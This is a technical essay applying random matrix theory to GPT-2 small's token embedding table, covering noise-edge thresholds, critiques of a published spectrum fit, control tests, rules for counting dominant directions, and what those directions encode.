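A table of random numbers also has a largest singular value, so to interpret the top of GPT-2's spectrum we need to know how large a value chance alone could produce. Random matrix theory lets us calculate this precisely. GPT-2 small's table has about 65 tokens for every column, so the singular values of pure noise would spread by only about 12% either way, and real outliers are easy to see. Having so many more rows than columns also weakens Seddik's test of GPT-2's table, because the noise curve in that test would match almost any broad bulk.

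### The spectrum of equal-variance noise

Suppose every entry of a table is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance σ². The true variance is then σ² in every direction. The measured variances, which are the eigenvalues λ of EᵀE/V, still differ because the rows always happen to spread a little more than average along some directions in the 768-dimensional space.

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how much they differ. Let γ be the aspect ratio, d/V. In a large table, the eigenvalues fill a band between

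λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)²,

and their density inside it is

f(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πγσ²λ).

Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, add that the largest and smallest eigenvalues converge to the two edges of the band. Pure noise in a large table therefore produces no eigenvalues well outside it.

For GPT-2 small, γ is 768/50,257, or 0.0153, and √γ is 0.124. The band of eigenvalues runs from 0.77σ² to 1.26σ². The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so they lie within 12.4% of σ√V. If the vocabulary had only 768 tokens, the eigenvalues would run from 0 to 4σ², although the true variance would still be σ² in every direction.

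After centring, GPT-2's embedding table has an average variance of about 0.015 per direction. Equal-variance noise with that average would have singular values between about 24 and 31. On a logarithmic axis, all 768 would span about a tenth of the distance between 10 and 100. A bulk that slopes much more steeply than this is not equal-variance noise.

The median eigenvalue is a better estimate of σ² than the average variance, which includes the contribution of the dominant directions. For pure noise of this shape, the median is within about 1% of σ², and a few outliers hardly change it. Once σ² is estimated this way, there is nothing left to adjust, so the rest of the bulk can be used to test whether the spectrum fits the band.

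The edges stay in the same place for any independent entries with mean 0, equal variance and a finite fourth moment, even if the entries aren't normally distributed. We therefore could not infer the shape of the noise distribution from a good fit.

### How strong a direction has to be

Now let one direction have a true variance of (1 + θ)σ², while all the others keep σ². Statisticians call this a spiked model, and θ is the spike's excess variance. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein worked out what happens to the largest eigenvalue. If θ is at most √γ, it stays at the edge of the noise band, and the spectrum does not reveal the direction. If θ is greater than √γ, an outlier appears at

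λ = σ²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

Expressed as total variance, the threshold is σ²(1 + √γ), which is the form *Augmented James–Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions* (2026) uses. For GPT-2 small, a direction needs 12.4% more variance than the noise to reach this threshold.

The direction that the computer finds is not exactly the true one, because noise tilts it. Johnstone and Yang give the squared cosine between the two as

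(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ),

or zero below the threshold. With an excess of 0.2, the outlier is at 1.2 × (1 + 0.0153/0.2), or 1.29 times σ². The squared cosine is (1 − 0.0153/0.04) / 1.076, or 0.57, so the measured direction is about 41 degrees from the true one. With an excess of 0.5, the squared cosine is 0.91 and the angle is 17 degrees.

| Excess variance θ | Largest eigenvalue / σ² | Largest singular value / (σ√V) | Squared alignment |
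|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 (the edge) | 1.12 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2.03 | 1.42 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 3.61 | 0.999 |

When the excess is 0.2, the outlier's singular value is only 1% above the edge, too little to notice on a plot. A calculation can still detect it, because the outlier's eigenvalue is 0.029 above the edge, nearly five times the standard deviation of 0.006 that Johnstone and Yang's formula gives for normally distributed data.

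GPT-2 is close to the last row of the table, since its published isotropy score implies that its top direction has about 13 times the average variance. Chance could not produce a ratio that high, and noise barely affects the measured direction.

The threshold is also low in absolute terms. In Seddik's model, half the words sit at μ and half at −μ before noise is added, so the excess variance is ‖μ‖²/σ². An outlier appears once ‖μ‖ exceeds 0.35σ, while a typical noise vector in 768 dimensions has length 27.7σ. A division of the vocabulary would therefore be detectable even if it moved each word by little more than 1% of its vector's length.

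Seddik derives a slightly higher threshold, γ + √γ, which is 0.139 for GPT-2. The derivation adds the variance of the signal to that of the noise but leaves out chance correlations between them. Real embedding tables contain those correlations, so √γ is the right threshold for them, though the difference hardly matters for GPT-2.

### Noise with unequal variances

The bulk of a real table may have more variance in some directions than in others even if it contains no separate signal. The Silverstein law covers this case by giving the distribution of eigenvalues that a table with V rows would show for a given list of true variances τ. *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) traces the underlying result to Marchenko and Pastur in 1967 and credits Silverstein with its most elegant form in 1995.

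The law works with a function g(z), the average of 1/(z − λ) over all the eigenvalues, where z is a complex number. Knowing g for every z is equivalent to knowing the distribution. In the notation of Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices*, the equation rearranges to

g(z) = average over τ of 1 / ( z − τ[1 − γ + γz·g(z)] ).

Since g appears on both sides, the equation usually has to be solved numerically. If every τ equals σ², the solution is the Marchenko-Pastur law.

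When a table has far more rows than columns, γ is close to zero. At γ = 0, the bracket becomes 1 and g(z) is the average of 1/(z − τ), so the eigenvalues have the same distribution as the true variances.

*Efficient Computation of Limit Spectra of Sample Covariance Matrices* (Dobriban, 2015) gives an example with γ = 0.01, not far from GPT-2's value. Half of the true variances are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the other half are at the whole numbers from 2 to 11. The computed spectrum has 11 separate clusters, one for the even spread and one for each whole number, although the clusters at 10 and 11 nearly touch.

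The equation also implies that if the true variances have mean 1 and standard deviation s, the eigenvalues have mean 1 and standard deviation √(s² + γ). For GPT-2, γ barely widens the spectrum unless s is small.

Unequal noise also changes the detection threshold. If the true variances in the bulk are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the measured eigenvalues reach 1.63, and a separate direction needs a true variance above about 1.53 to stand out. An analyst who assumed equal variances and used the edge at 1.26 would count about 180 of the 768 directions as outliers, although none is separate from the bulk.

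### Seddik's test on GPT-2

In an appendix to a theoretical paper, Seddik centred GPT-2 small's token table and computed the singular values of E and the eigenvalues of EᵀE/V. On a logarithmic plot, about 10 to 30 singular values stand clearly above a bulk that quickly flattens out. Seddik also plots a histogram of the bulk eigenvalues with a Silverstein curve and describes the agreement as near-exact. Seddik interprets the eigenvalues above the edge of the curve as coming from a low-rank signal, and concludes that a "top-r plus isotropic noise" model, with r far below d, describes the table well.

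The outliers are good evidence for dominant directions. They agree with the estimates from GPT-2's isotropy scores, which suggested that more than eight directions stand out after centring. They are also visible in the plot of singular values even without the Silverstein curve.

The agreement between the curve and the bulk is much weaker evidence, because Seddik estimated the covariance matrix used for the curve from the same embedding table. The argument against the test follows from the width rule and depends on how Seddik made the estimate, which the appendix doesn't specify.

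Applying the Silverstein law to the embedding table's own covariance matrix, the simplest choice, would count the spread due to chance twice, because the matrix's eigenvalues already include it. The table below gives the standard deviation of the bulk eigenvalues as a percentage of their mean.

| True variances | Measured eigenvalues | Silverstein curve | Excess width of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
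| 0% | 12% | 17% | 41% |
| 25% | 28% | 31% | 9% |
| 50% | 52% | 53% | 3% |
| 100% | 101% | 102% | 1% |

If the true variances differ by 50% or more, the curve and the histogram would look almost identical whether the table's rows represented meaning, word frequency or nothing at all, because the law's output would be very close to the eigenvalues put into it.

With isotropic noise, however, the curve would be visibly wider than the histogram. It would run from 0.69 to 1.39 times the noise variance, while the histogram would run only from 0.77 to 1.26. If Seddik did use the table's own covariance matrix, near-exact agreement between the two is evidence against isotropic noise.

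The other possibility is that Seddik first removed the chance spread from the eigenvalues. *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* (El Karoui, 2006) describes how to do this by searching for the true variances whose predicted spectrum best matches the observed one. A curve produced this way should fit the histogram, because the variances were chosen to make it fit.

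The fit cannot establish isotropic noise in either case. If the noise were isotropic, the Marchenko-Pastur law would describe the bulk with a single adjustable number, σ². The Silverstein law allows a different variance in every direction, so a good fit doesn't show whether those variances are equal. Seddik partly concedes this elsewhere in the paper, listing noise with a general covariance matrix as a possible extension and remarking that this would be closer to the GPT-2 experiment.

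The paper also calls the limit where the vocabulary is much larger than d "impractical", but GPT-2's vocabulary is 65 times d, which is close to that limit for this purpose. Seddik's simulations use much smaller vocabularies, such as 800 words in 500 dimensions. At that ratio, the eigenvalues of equal-variance noise would run from 0.04 to 3.2 and a curve based on the raw covariance matrix would be clearly wrong, so the same comparison would have been a demanding test.

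The best defence of the experiment is that it only illustrates a modelling choice. The theorems do not rely on it, and a model with one signal direction and isotropic noise is a sensible starting point. In the spectrum of GPT-2's embedding table, a few values lie far above the rest, which are crowded together, and that is enough for an illustration.

Other work supports using Gaussian models for word vectors. In *Word Representations Concentrate and This is Good News!*, Couillet, Cinar and colleagues (2020) represented documents by weighted averages of GloVe or word2vec vectors. They computed a matrix of similarities between documents, then repeated the calculation with random Gaussian vectors that had the same means and covariances. The entries and spectra of the two matrices behaved alike. A theory of averaged word vectors may therefore need only their means and covariances.

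However, this result also shows why a match with random data does not prove that something is noise. One comparison used 1,100 documents from two very different discussion groups, one about Christianity and one for classified advertisements. The distances between documents still formed a single hump, close to the one that Gaussian vectors would produce.

### Controls that could give a different answer

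A better test compares the table with something that could disagree with it. Three controls are easy to run on GPT-2's centred table.

| Control | What it preserves | What it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the values within each column | The values in each column, and so its mean and variance | Columns vary independently, and any token could have any value in a column |
| Flip the sign of each entry at random | The size of every entry, and so the length of every row | Entries are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative |
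| Compare random halves of the vocabulary | Complete token vectors | The direction is an accident of which tokens are in the table |

Shuffling within columns is a control used in parallel analysis. According to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), Horn introduced the method in 1965, using simulated data with the same variances as the original but without its correlations. The shuffled version instead randomly reassigns each column's 50,257 values among the tokens, with a separate shuffle for each column. The analyst repeats this several times and compares the singular values of the real and shuffled tables.

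*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) explains why this works. A low-rank signal depends on many columns varying together, so shuffling turns it into something like weak noise. Independent noise looks the same after shuffling. The top singular value of the shuffled table therefore estimates the upper edge of the noise.

The proof requires each signal direction to involve many columns. The toy table of fruit and computing words doesn't meet this requirement, because its dominant direction lies entirely along the first column, whose entries are 3, 3, −3 and −3. Their squares add up to 36 in any order, so every shuffled table has a singular value of at least 6, and the real table's value of 6 can never exceed it. Random sign flips fail for the same reason. Rotating the table at random first avoids this problem, since it spreads every direction over all the columns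 without changing the singular values.

Dobriban's proof also excludes the case where d/V shrinks towards zero, and in his simulations the method did not always work there. It can fail because shuffling preserves the variance that the signal adds to each column, which makes the noise look stronger than it is. GPT-2's ratio of 0.0153 is small enough for this to matter. If the dominant directions held 10% of the total variance, spread over all the columns, the shuffled edge would rise from 1.26 to 1.40 times the true noise variance. A further direction would then need an excess variance of about 0.34 to be visible, compared with 0.124 in theory, so shuffling is likely to miss weak directions when strong ones are present.

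Shuffling mixes values from long and short token vectors, so every row of the shuffled table ends up with about the same length. If the real rows have different amounts of noise, this can lead an analyst to mistake some noise for signal. For example, if half the tokens had four times the noise variance of the other half, the real noise band would extend to 1.31 times the average variance, but the shuffled band would end at 1.26.

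*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example of a table with one real signal direction and noise whose variance differs between blocks of entries. Shuffling picked out eleven directions, but flipping each entry's sign with probability one half picked out only the real one. Sign flips preserve the size of every entry, so noisy parts of the table stay noisy, but they break up the signal by scrambling its pattern of signs.

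If there is no signal, and the entries are independent and symmetric around zero, the real table is no more likely than any flipped one to have the largest top singular value. The chance that its top singular value exceeds those of all the flipped tables is therefore at most 1 in 20 with 19 flipped tables, and at most 1 in 100 with 99. This bound holds for tables of any size, whereas the Marchenko-Pastur edge is exact only in the limit as the table's dimensions go to infinity.

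Unless GPT-2's table is centred first, the flips turn its average vector into extra noise and raise the apparent noise variance by more than a third.

Neither shuffling nor flipping can show that the table is low rank plus noise, because both compare it with a table whose columns vary independently. Suppose again that the true variances run evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, along directions that do not line up with the columns. Each column then has a variance close to 1 because it mixes all these directions. The eigenvalues of the shuffled and flipped tables would lie in a narrow band ending near 1.26, and the real table would again have about 180 eigenvalues above it. We would correctly reject independent columns, but those 180 eigenvalues would come from a broad bulk rather than a few dominant directions.

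The analyst splits the tokens into two random halves, centres each half and finds its principal directions. A real direction should appear in both halves. If the noise were isotropic, a principal direction from one half would be unrelated to any direction from the other, and their squared cosine would average 1/768, or 0.0013.

Each half has an aspect ratio of 0.0306, so the alignment formula predicts a weaker match with the true direction than for the full table. The expected squared cosine between the two halves' estimates is the product of their squared alignments. It is about 0.04 for an excess variance of 0.2, 0.68 for an excess of 0.5, and above 0.99 for a direction with 13 times the noise variance. GPT-2's strongest direction should therefore be almost identical in the two halves.

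This control can also test whether the bulk is isotropic. Bun and colleagues calculated the expected overlap between eigenvectors from two independent samples. When the true variances are nearly equal, with mean 1 and a standard deviation of s, the average squared cosine is 1/d times

1 + s²(λ − 1)(λ′ − 1)/q²,

where λ and λ′ are the eigenvalues of the two directions and q is the aspect ratio of each sample. If the true variances in GPT-2's bulk differed by just 5%, directions at the upper edge would overlap about 39% more than chance predicts. Averaging over many pairs of neighbouring directions would make such a difference measurable. Bun and colleagues note that estimating a small spread from the eigenvalues alone is much less reliable, and can even give a negative variance.

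They applied the method to the daily returns of 300 American stocks, comparing 2004–2008 with 2008–2013. The overlaps between the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues did not match the theory's predictions, presumably because the real patterns in the market had changed. Random halves of a vocabulary avoid this problem because both come from the same trained embedding table.

However, tokens are not independent draws. *Hello* with and without a leading space may have similar vectors, and a random split will often put one in each half. A direction that depends on such pairs would then appear in both halves even if it had no wider importance. Keeping near-identical tokens in the same half makes the test fairer. Near-duplicates also widen the noise band. If every vector appeared twice, the table would effectively have half as many rows, and the band would run from 0.68 to 1.38.

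Even with these precautions, a direction that appears in both halves could come from a low-rank signal or from a bulk with unequal variances. The comparison shows only that the unequal variance is a stable property of the table.

Seddik's comparison would become a test that the table could fail if it used a small sample of tokens. With 1,536 random tokens, the aspect ratio is 0.5, and even noise with equal variance in every direction would have eigenvalues from 0.09 to 2.9 times that variance. Given the covariance of the full table, the Silverstein law predicts how widely the sample's eigenvalues should spread. This prediction should be wrong if token vectors differ greatly in length or form tight clusters. If it is right, the rows behave like independent draws with a common covariance matrix, though that matrix could still be far from isotropic.

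The other check compares the trained table with its random starting values, which are pure noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) made this comparison for weight matrices in the Pythia language model. The matrices matched the Marchenko-Pastur law before training, and many developed outliers during it. For GPT-2's embedding table, the default starting values in Hugging Face's version have a standard deviation of 0.02, or a variance of 0.0004. The trained table's average variance is 0.015, nearly 40 times as large. If OpenAI used the same setting, most of the bulk's variance must have arisen during training rather than being left over from the starting noise.

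## Counting the dominant directions

Seddik read about 10 to 30 outliers off a plot of GPT-2's centred embedding table. A popular rule of thumb gives 8 for the same table, and a count based on the equal-variance noise edge could be in the hundreds. The available rules have different purposes and make different assumptions about the noise. Their counts agree when the spectrum has a clear gap but can otherwise differ widely.

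### Two test spectra

Two invented spectra show this. Both belong to tables of GPT-2 small's shape, with 50,257 rows and 768 columns.

The three-signal spectrum has noise of variance 1 in every direction, plus three directions with excess variances of 12, 4 and 2, so the correct count is r = 3. The outlier formula in the previous section gives top three covariance eigenvalues of 13.02, 5.02 and 3.02, and the other 765 lie between 0.77 and 1.26. The singular values, in units of √V, are 3.61, 2.24 and 1.74, followed by a bulk between 0.88 and 1.12.

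In the power-law spectrum, the jth eigenvalue is 1/j, so the jth singular value is proportional to 1/√j. The values fall smoothly from first to last, so there is no correct value for r, the number of dominant directions.

### The bend in the plot and the d/100 rule

The oldest method is to plot the singular values in order and look for the point where the steep drop levels off. The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed this "scree plot" in 1966. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) calls it popular but vague, since Cattell never specified which feature of the plot separates signal from noise.

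One way to make the method mechanical is to draw a straight line from the first point to the last, find the point farthest below it, and count the values before that point. This gives 3 for the three-signal spectrum however many values the analyst plots. For the power-law spectrum, it gives 53 if the plot shows all 768 values, 13 if it shows the first 100, and 6 if it shows the first 30. Using a logarithmic vertical axis for the 768-value plot changes the count from 53 to 114. With both axes logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with no bend.

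Mu and Viswanath suggested removing about d/100 directions to improve word vectors. For 768 columns, that is 7.68, which rounds to 8. This rule doesn't use the spectrum, so it isn't an estimate of r. It gives 8 for both test cases and would also give 8 for pure noise.

### Thresholds for equal-variance noise

The simplest rule is to count the eigenvalues above the Marchenko-Pastur edge, which is 1.26σ² for a table of this shape. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise falls just above the edge about one time in six, so a margin of about 1% is sensible. The rule detects all three signals in the three-signal spectrum.

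The formula for the edge assumes that the noise has equal variance in every direction, and the power-law spectrum violates this assumption badly. About 300 directions lie above the edge if we estimate σ² from the median eigenvalue, but 84 do if we use the average eigenvalue. For the three-signal spectrum, both estimates give 3 directions.

A higher threshold makes sense for someone who wants to recover the signal table S as accurately as possible. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, worked out which singular values to keep so that the squared error of the reconstruction is smallest. The threshold is λ\*σ√V, where

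λ\* = √[ 2(γ + 1) + 8γ / ( (γ + 1) + √(γ² + 14γ + 1) ) ].

For a square table this is 4/√3, or 2.31, as in the paper's title. For GPT-2's shape it is 1.445, which is 29% above the edge of the noise singular values. If σ is unknown, the threshold for GPT-2's shape is about 1.45 times the median singular value.

The threshold for keeping a direction is so high because the data are noisy even when the direction is known. In a very tall table, a signal's direction is known almost perfectly, but each word's position along it still contains noise of variance σ². Keeping the direction adds this noise to the reconstruction, while dropping it loses the signal's own variance, θσ². Keeping it therefore reduces the error only if θ is greater than 1. For GPT-2's shape, the exact requirement is an excess variance of about 1.06, compared with 0.124 for detecting the direction.

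A fourth signal with an excess of 0.5 would therefore be clearly above the noise edge, but Gavish and Donoho's rule would still drop it. Both counts would be correct, because counting the signals above the edge gives the number of directions that noise cannot explain, while the rule gives the number worth keeping in a reconstruction.

Their rule also assumes equal-variance noise and a small, fixed number of signals. On the power-law spectrum it keeps about 180 directions.

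### Rules for other kinds of noise

ScreeNOT extends this threshold to noise with unequal variances. The analyst supplies a generous upper limit k on the number of signals. The method discards the top k singular values, since some of them may contain signal, and fills the gap with k invented values that continue the shape of the bulk:

ỹᵢ = yₖ₊₁ + [1 − ((i − 1)/k)^(2/3)] / (2^(2/3) − 1) × (yₖ₊₁ − y₂ₖ₊₁).

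The result is an estimate of the noise spectrum, from which the method calculates the threshold with the smallest reconstruction error. In the limit of a very tall table, the squared threshold L solves

average over t of (2t − L) / (L − t)² = 0,

where t runs over the squares of the estimated noise singular values. If they are all equal, L is 2t, which matches the tall-table argument above.

Donoho and colleagues tested ScreeNOT on a 500 × 500 table with four signals of sizes 4, 3, 2 and 1 in correlated noise. It kept three signals, the number that gave the smallest error. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that parallel analysis may be better for users who only want to count significant directions.

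ScreeNOT still assumes that the noise spectrum ends at a definite edge and that all the signals are among the top k values, where the analyst chooses k. When there is no edge, the number of directions it keeps depends on k. With the power-law spectrum, it keeps 9 directions if k is 20 and about 40 if k is 100. The values it fills in for the top k always stop at a similar fraction of the way up the removed part of the curve, so it keeps roughly 0.4k directions.

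Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used this method on GPT-2 and estimated a rank of about 11 for the average internal vectors at each position in a text. The figure is therefore not a count of GPT-2's dominant token directions.

Parallel analysis, the shuffling control from the previous section, also needs a stopping rule, and Hong and colleagues describe two. The pairwise rule compares the kth unshuffled singular value with the kth shuffled one, while the upper-edge rule compares every unshuffled value with the largest shuffled one. The upper-edge rule never selects more directions than the pairwise rule. If every direction in the power-law table draws equally on all the columns, the upper-edge rule selects about 84 directions and the pairwise rule about 90.

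Strong signals raise the shuffled edge and can hide weak ones. *Deterministic parallel analysis* addresses this with deflation, which subtracts each accepted direction from the table and recalculates the edge before testing the next. According to the paper, this can start a cascade, in which each accepted direction lowers the edge enough to admit another. On the power-law spectrum, the cascade continues until deflation has accepted all 768 directions, even if each has to exceed the edge by 5%.

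### Stable rank and effective rank

Some researchers avoid choosing a cut-off and summarise the whole spectrum in one number. Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value:

stable rank = Σsᵢ² / s₁².

Effective rank uses each singular value's share of the total, pᵢ = sᵢ / Σs, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

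Both measures equal d when all the singular values are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report both for the attention and feed-forward weights of small language models, along with the number of singular values above a fixed cut-off.

| Rule | Three signals | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Bend, all 768 values plotted | 3 | 53 |
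| Bend, first 100 values plotted | 3 | 13 |
| d/100 | 8 | 8 |
| Marchenko-Pastur edge, σ² from the median | 3 | about 300 |
| Gavish and Donoho's threshold | 3 | about 180 |
| ScreeNOT, upper limit 20 | 3 | 9 |
| ScreeNOT, upper limit 100 | 3 | about 40 |
| Parallel analysis, upper edge | 3 | about 84 |
| Parallel analysis, deflation and 5% margin | 3 | 768 |
| Stable rank | 60 | 7.2 |
| Effective rank | 764 | 608 |

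Every rule in the table that chooses a cut-off, except d/100, finds the three signals. For the power law, the same rules give counts from 9 to 768.

Neither stable rank nor effective rank counts the dominant directions. Stable rank depends mostly on the largest singular value. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) warns that it can stay near 1 when one singular value dominates, even if many other directions are active, and prefers effective rank because effective rank predicts how far a weight matrix can be compressed. Effective rank has the opposite weakness here, since three strong signals among 768 directions barely change it. The two measures put the test spectra in the same order for different reasons, and their values for the power-law spectrum differ by a factor of 84. Squaring the singular values before taking their shares would reduce that spectrum's effective rank from 608 to about 152,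 so a published effective rank is hard to interpret without its formula.

Centring affects stable rank much more than effective rank. Based on the vector lengths in the earlier section, the mean vector accounts for over a quarter of the total squared length in GPT-2 small's uncentred table, so the table's stable rank is at most about 3.7. After centring, the top direction has about 13 times the average variance, which gives a stable rank of about 768/13, or 59. Adding a mean vector as large as GPT-2's to a table of equal-variance noise would lower the table's effective rank only from about 767 to 737.

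Stable rank also depends on whether tokens are weighted by frequency. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) proves that the token vectors in a running text have a low stable rank even if the embedding table is random Gaussian noise, because common tokens repeat. If *the* makes up 5.89% of the text, as in Yokoi and colleagues' counts, the stable rank cannot be much above 1/0.0589, or about 17. A low stable rank measured on text is therefore not evidence of dominant directions in the table.

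### Why the counts for GPT-2 differ

Correctly applied methods can give different counts for the same table. Suppose a table of GPT-2's shape had 20 directions with variances far above the rest, and the true variances of the other 748 were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. An analyst looking at the plot would count 20, while the d/100 rule would give 8. The equal-variance edge at 1.26 would give about 195, which is the 20 outliers plus about 175 directions from the upper part of the bulk. Gavish and Donoho's threshold would also give 20, but only because it happens to lie above this entire bulk.

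GPT-2's real table could easily produce a similar disagreement. Its count of 8 comes from a recipe for improving word similarities, and Seddik's 10 to 30 is based on how one plot looks on a logarithmic scale. A count above the equal-variance edge would include every direction in the bulk with more than its share of variance. The outliers probably merge into the bulk fairly gradually, because a large gap would have given a single number rather than Seddik's wide range.

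An analyst should therefore report the rule along with the count and check how much the count changes under other rules. If an edge rule, ScreeNOT with two different limits and parallel analysis all gave about 20 for GPT-2, r would be a property of the table. If they disagreed, as they do for the power law, the analyst should publish the spectrum and leave r out.

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, show what can go wrong when the cut between signal and noise is chosen without using the spectrum. They assume that the eigenvalues of an embedding covariance matrix follow a power law, which they derive from word frequencies, then call the first r eigenvalues signal and the rest noise. One of their lemmas states that every eigenvalue after the rth is below the detection threshold for noise whose variance is the average of those remaining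 eigenvalues. This cannot be right just after the cut. With 768 directions, an exponent of 1.5 and a cut at r = 20, the 21st eigenvalue is about 21 times that average. Adding more directions increases the ratio, because the average shrinks towards zero while the 21st eigenvalue stays the same.

### Choosing the number of columns

A related question is how many columns a word-embedding table should have in the first place. Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, answer it by treating the PMI matrix, or another matrix of co-occurrence statistics, as a true signal plus error from having only a limited amount of text. They compare a trained table Ê with the ideal table E by the size of

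EEᵀ − ÊÊᵀ,

the difference between their inner products. Rotating either table leaves this unchanged, as it should, because a rotation does not affect how the words relate to one another. With too few columns, Ê loses real signal. With too many, it picks up noise, and the weakest signal directions are the ones that noise distorts most.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Split the corpus at random into two halves and compute the matrix from each. The signal cancels in the difference, so the spread of its entries gives the noise level σ.
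2. Compute the singular values of the full n × n matrix and subtract 2σ√n from each, replacing negative results with zero. This estimates the signal's spectrum.
3. Simulate clean and noisy matrices with that spectrum and noise level, and choose the number of columns with the smallest average loss.

The experiments used Text8, a standard benchmark corpus, and compared the method's results with the embedding sizes that scored best on two word-similarity tests and one analogy test.

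| Method | Predicted best | Within 5% of the best loss | Best on the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 129 | 67 to 218 | 56, 102 and 220 |
| GloVe | 719 | 290 to 1,286 | 220, 860 and 560 |

The agreement is reasonable, but the predicted ranges are wide, so the test is fairly easy. Choosing too many columns also does little harm, as skip-gram with 10,000 columns still reached 80% to 90% of its best performance. One weak point is the assumption that errors are equally large in every entry of the matrix, since the PMI of a rare pair is much less certain than that of a common one.

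The figure of 129 is the number of columns worth training, so it bears on the claim about the PMI matrix and is not a count of outliers in a trained table. The half-corpus method does show a better way to estimate noise, because it measures noise by repetition instead of inferring it from the shape of the bulk. The nearest equivalent for GPT-2 would be to train the model twice on different text and compare the inner products of the two tables.

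### Whether GPT-2 is typical

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic recent measurements in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small OLMo-style models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables, and computed the effective rank of each output embedding table as a percentage of its maximum.

Training settings strongly affected the effective rank. Among the 28-million-parameter models, some with nearly the same loss had effective ranks as far apart as 40% and 80%. Larger batches (more text per training step) and stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, gave higher effective ranks. Batch size had less effect in the larger models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches, frequent tokens dominate the updates and push many rows in similar directions.

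They also revisited the sudden changes that Godey and colleagues had seen in the smaller Pythia models. In Pythia-14M, the effective rank dropped sharply late in training, just as the model's predictions got worse. An OLMo-style model with nearly the same configuration showed neither effect. Another, trained on less text in smaller batches, had a much lower effective rank but performed no worse. Training a small model on a lot of text therefore does not inevitably collapse the spectrum.

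These figures cannot be converted into counts of dominant directions. The power-law spectrum, which has no break, gives an effective rank of about 80%, but many other spectra would give the same figure. The measurements also use uncentred tables from models smaller than GPT-2.

We therefore don't yet know whether GPT-2 is typical of current open models. There is reason to expect differences, because many newer models keep separate input and output embedding tables, and the optimiser and batch size both affect the spectrum. A fair comparison would prepare every table in the same way as GPT-2's and apply the same counting rules.

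## Finding out what the dominant directions and the bulk contain

In GPT-2 small, the strongest directions seem to reflect how common a token is and whether it begins with a space. Nobody has tested GPT-2's bulk in the same detail, but experiments on other word vectors and language models suggest that it contains useful information.

### How to read a direction

Let u be a unit vector, v_w the vector of token w, and μ the average token vector. The position of token w along u is ⟨v_w − μ, u⟩. An analyst computes this for all 50,257 tokens, sorts them, and reads the 30 or so at each end, along with a random sample from the middle. Reading only the ends can mislead, because those 60 tokens are about 0.1% of the vocabulary.

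The lists usually suggest a label, which the analyst should then check against properties of the tokens:

- **Frequency:** the logarithm of each token's count in a large corpus. OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, is the usual choice.
- **Spelling:** whether the token has a leading space, a capital letter or a digit, and how long it is.
- **Position in the vocabulary:** GPT-2's tokeniser built its vocabulary by repeatedly merging common pairs of pieces, so tokens with low numbers tend to be common ones.

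The squared correlation between a property and tokens' positions along a direction is the share of the direction's variance that the property accounts for. For a yes-or-no property, this share is p(1 − p)Δ²/λ, where p is the fraction of tokens with the property, Δ is the distance between the two groups' average positions, and λ is the variance along the direction. GPT-2's strongest centred direction has a λ of about 0.2. If a property held for half the tokens and explained all of this variance, the groups' averages would be only 0.9 apart, while a typical token lies 3.4 from the mean. A dominant direction can therefore be a small part of every token's vector.

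Token properties are also correlated with each other. Tokens with a leading space may be more common than those without one, so an analyst should compare tokens of similar frequency before attributing a difference between them to the space.

When two singular values are close, small changes to the table can mix their directions. If the values were exactly equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane would describe the table equally well, and the computer's choice between them would be arbitrary. Testing how well positions in the whole plane predict a property is therefore safer than labeling each direction separately.

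### Observations on GPT-2 small

A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined GPT-2 small's uncentred token table in December 2021 and later published the notes on the forum LessWrong. The table's first direction is almost exactly that of the mean vector, and every token lies on the same side of zero along it. This fits the earlier estimates, since the mean has length 2.05 and, if no direction has a variance much above 0.2, zero is at least 4.6 standard deviations from the average position along this direction.

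Tokens with a leading space and tokens without one form two clusters along the next two directions. If the first direction were exactly the mean's, centring would leave all the others unchanged, so these two should also be among the dominant directions of the centred table. The mean's direction may remain important too, since tokens vary along it.

The notes also cover individual coordinates, which are the columns of the table. A column would normally have no special status, because rotating the table preserves its spectrum. But GPT-2's normalisation steps multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, so the model can amplify a single coordinate. It amplifies coordinate 138 in many layers. Tokens that are frequent in OpenWebText or come early in the vocabulary tend to have high values in this coordinate. The researcher guessed that it holds a starting estimate of how likely each token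 is in any text.

Vector length is another possible measure of frequency, because common tokens have shorter vectors on average. The random-walk model predicts the opposite. Position along the first uncentred direction is a third possible measure. All three correlate with one another, but the notes do not include the correlation values.

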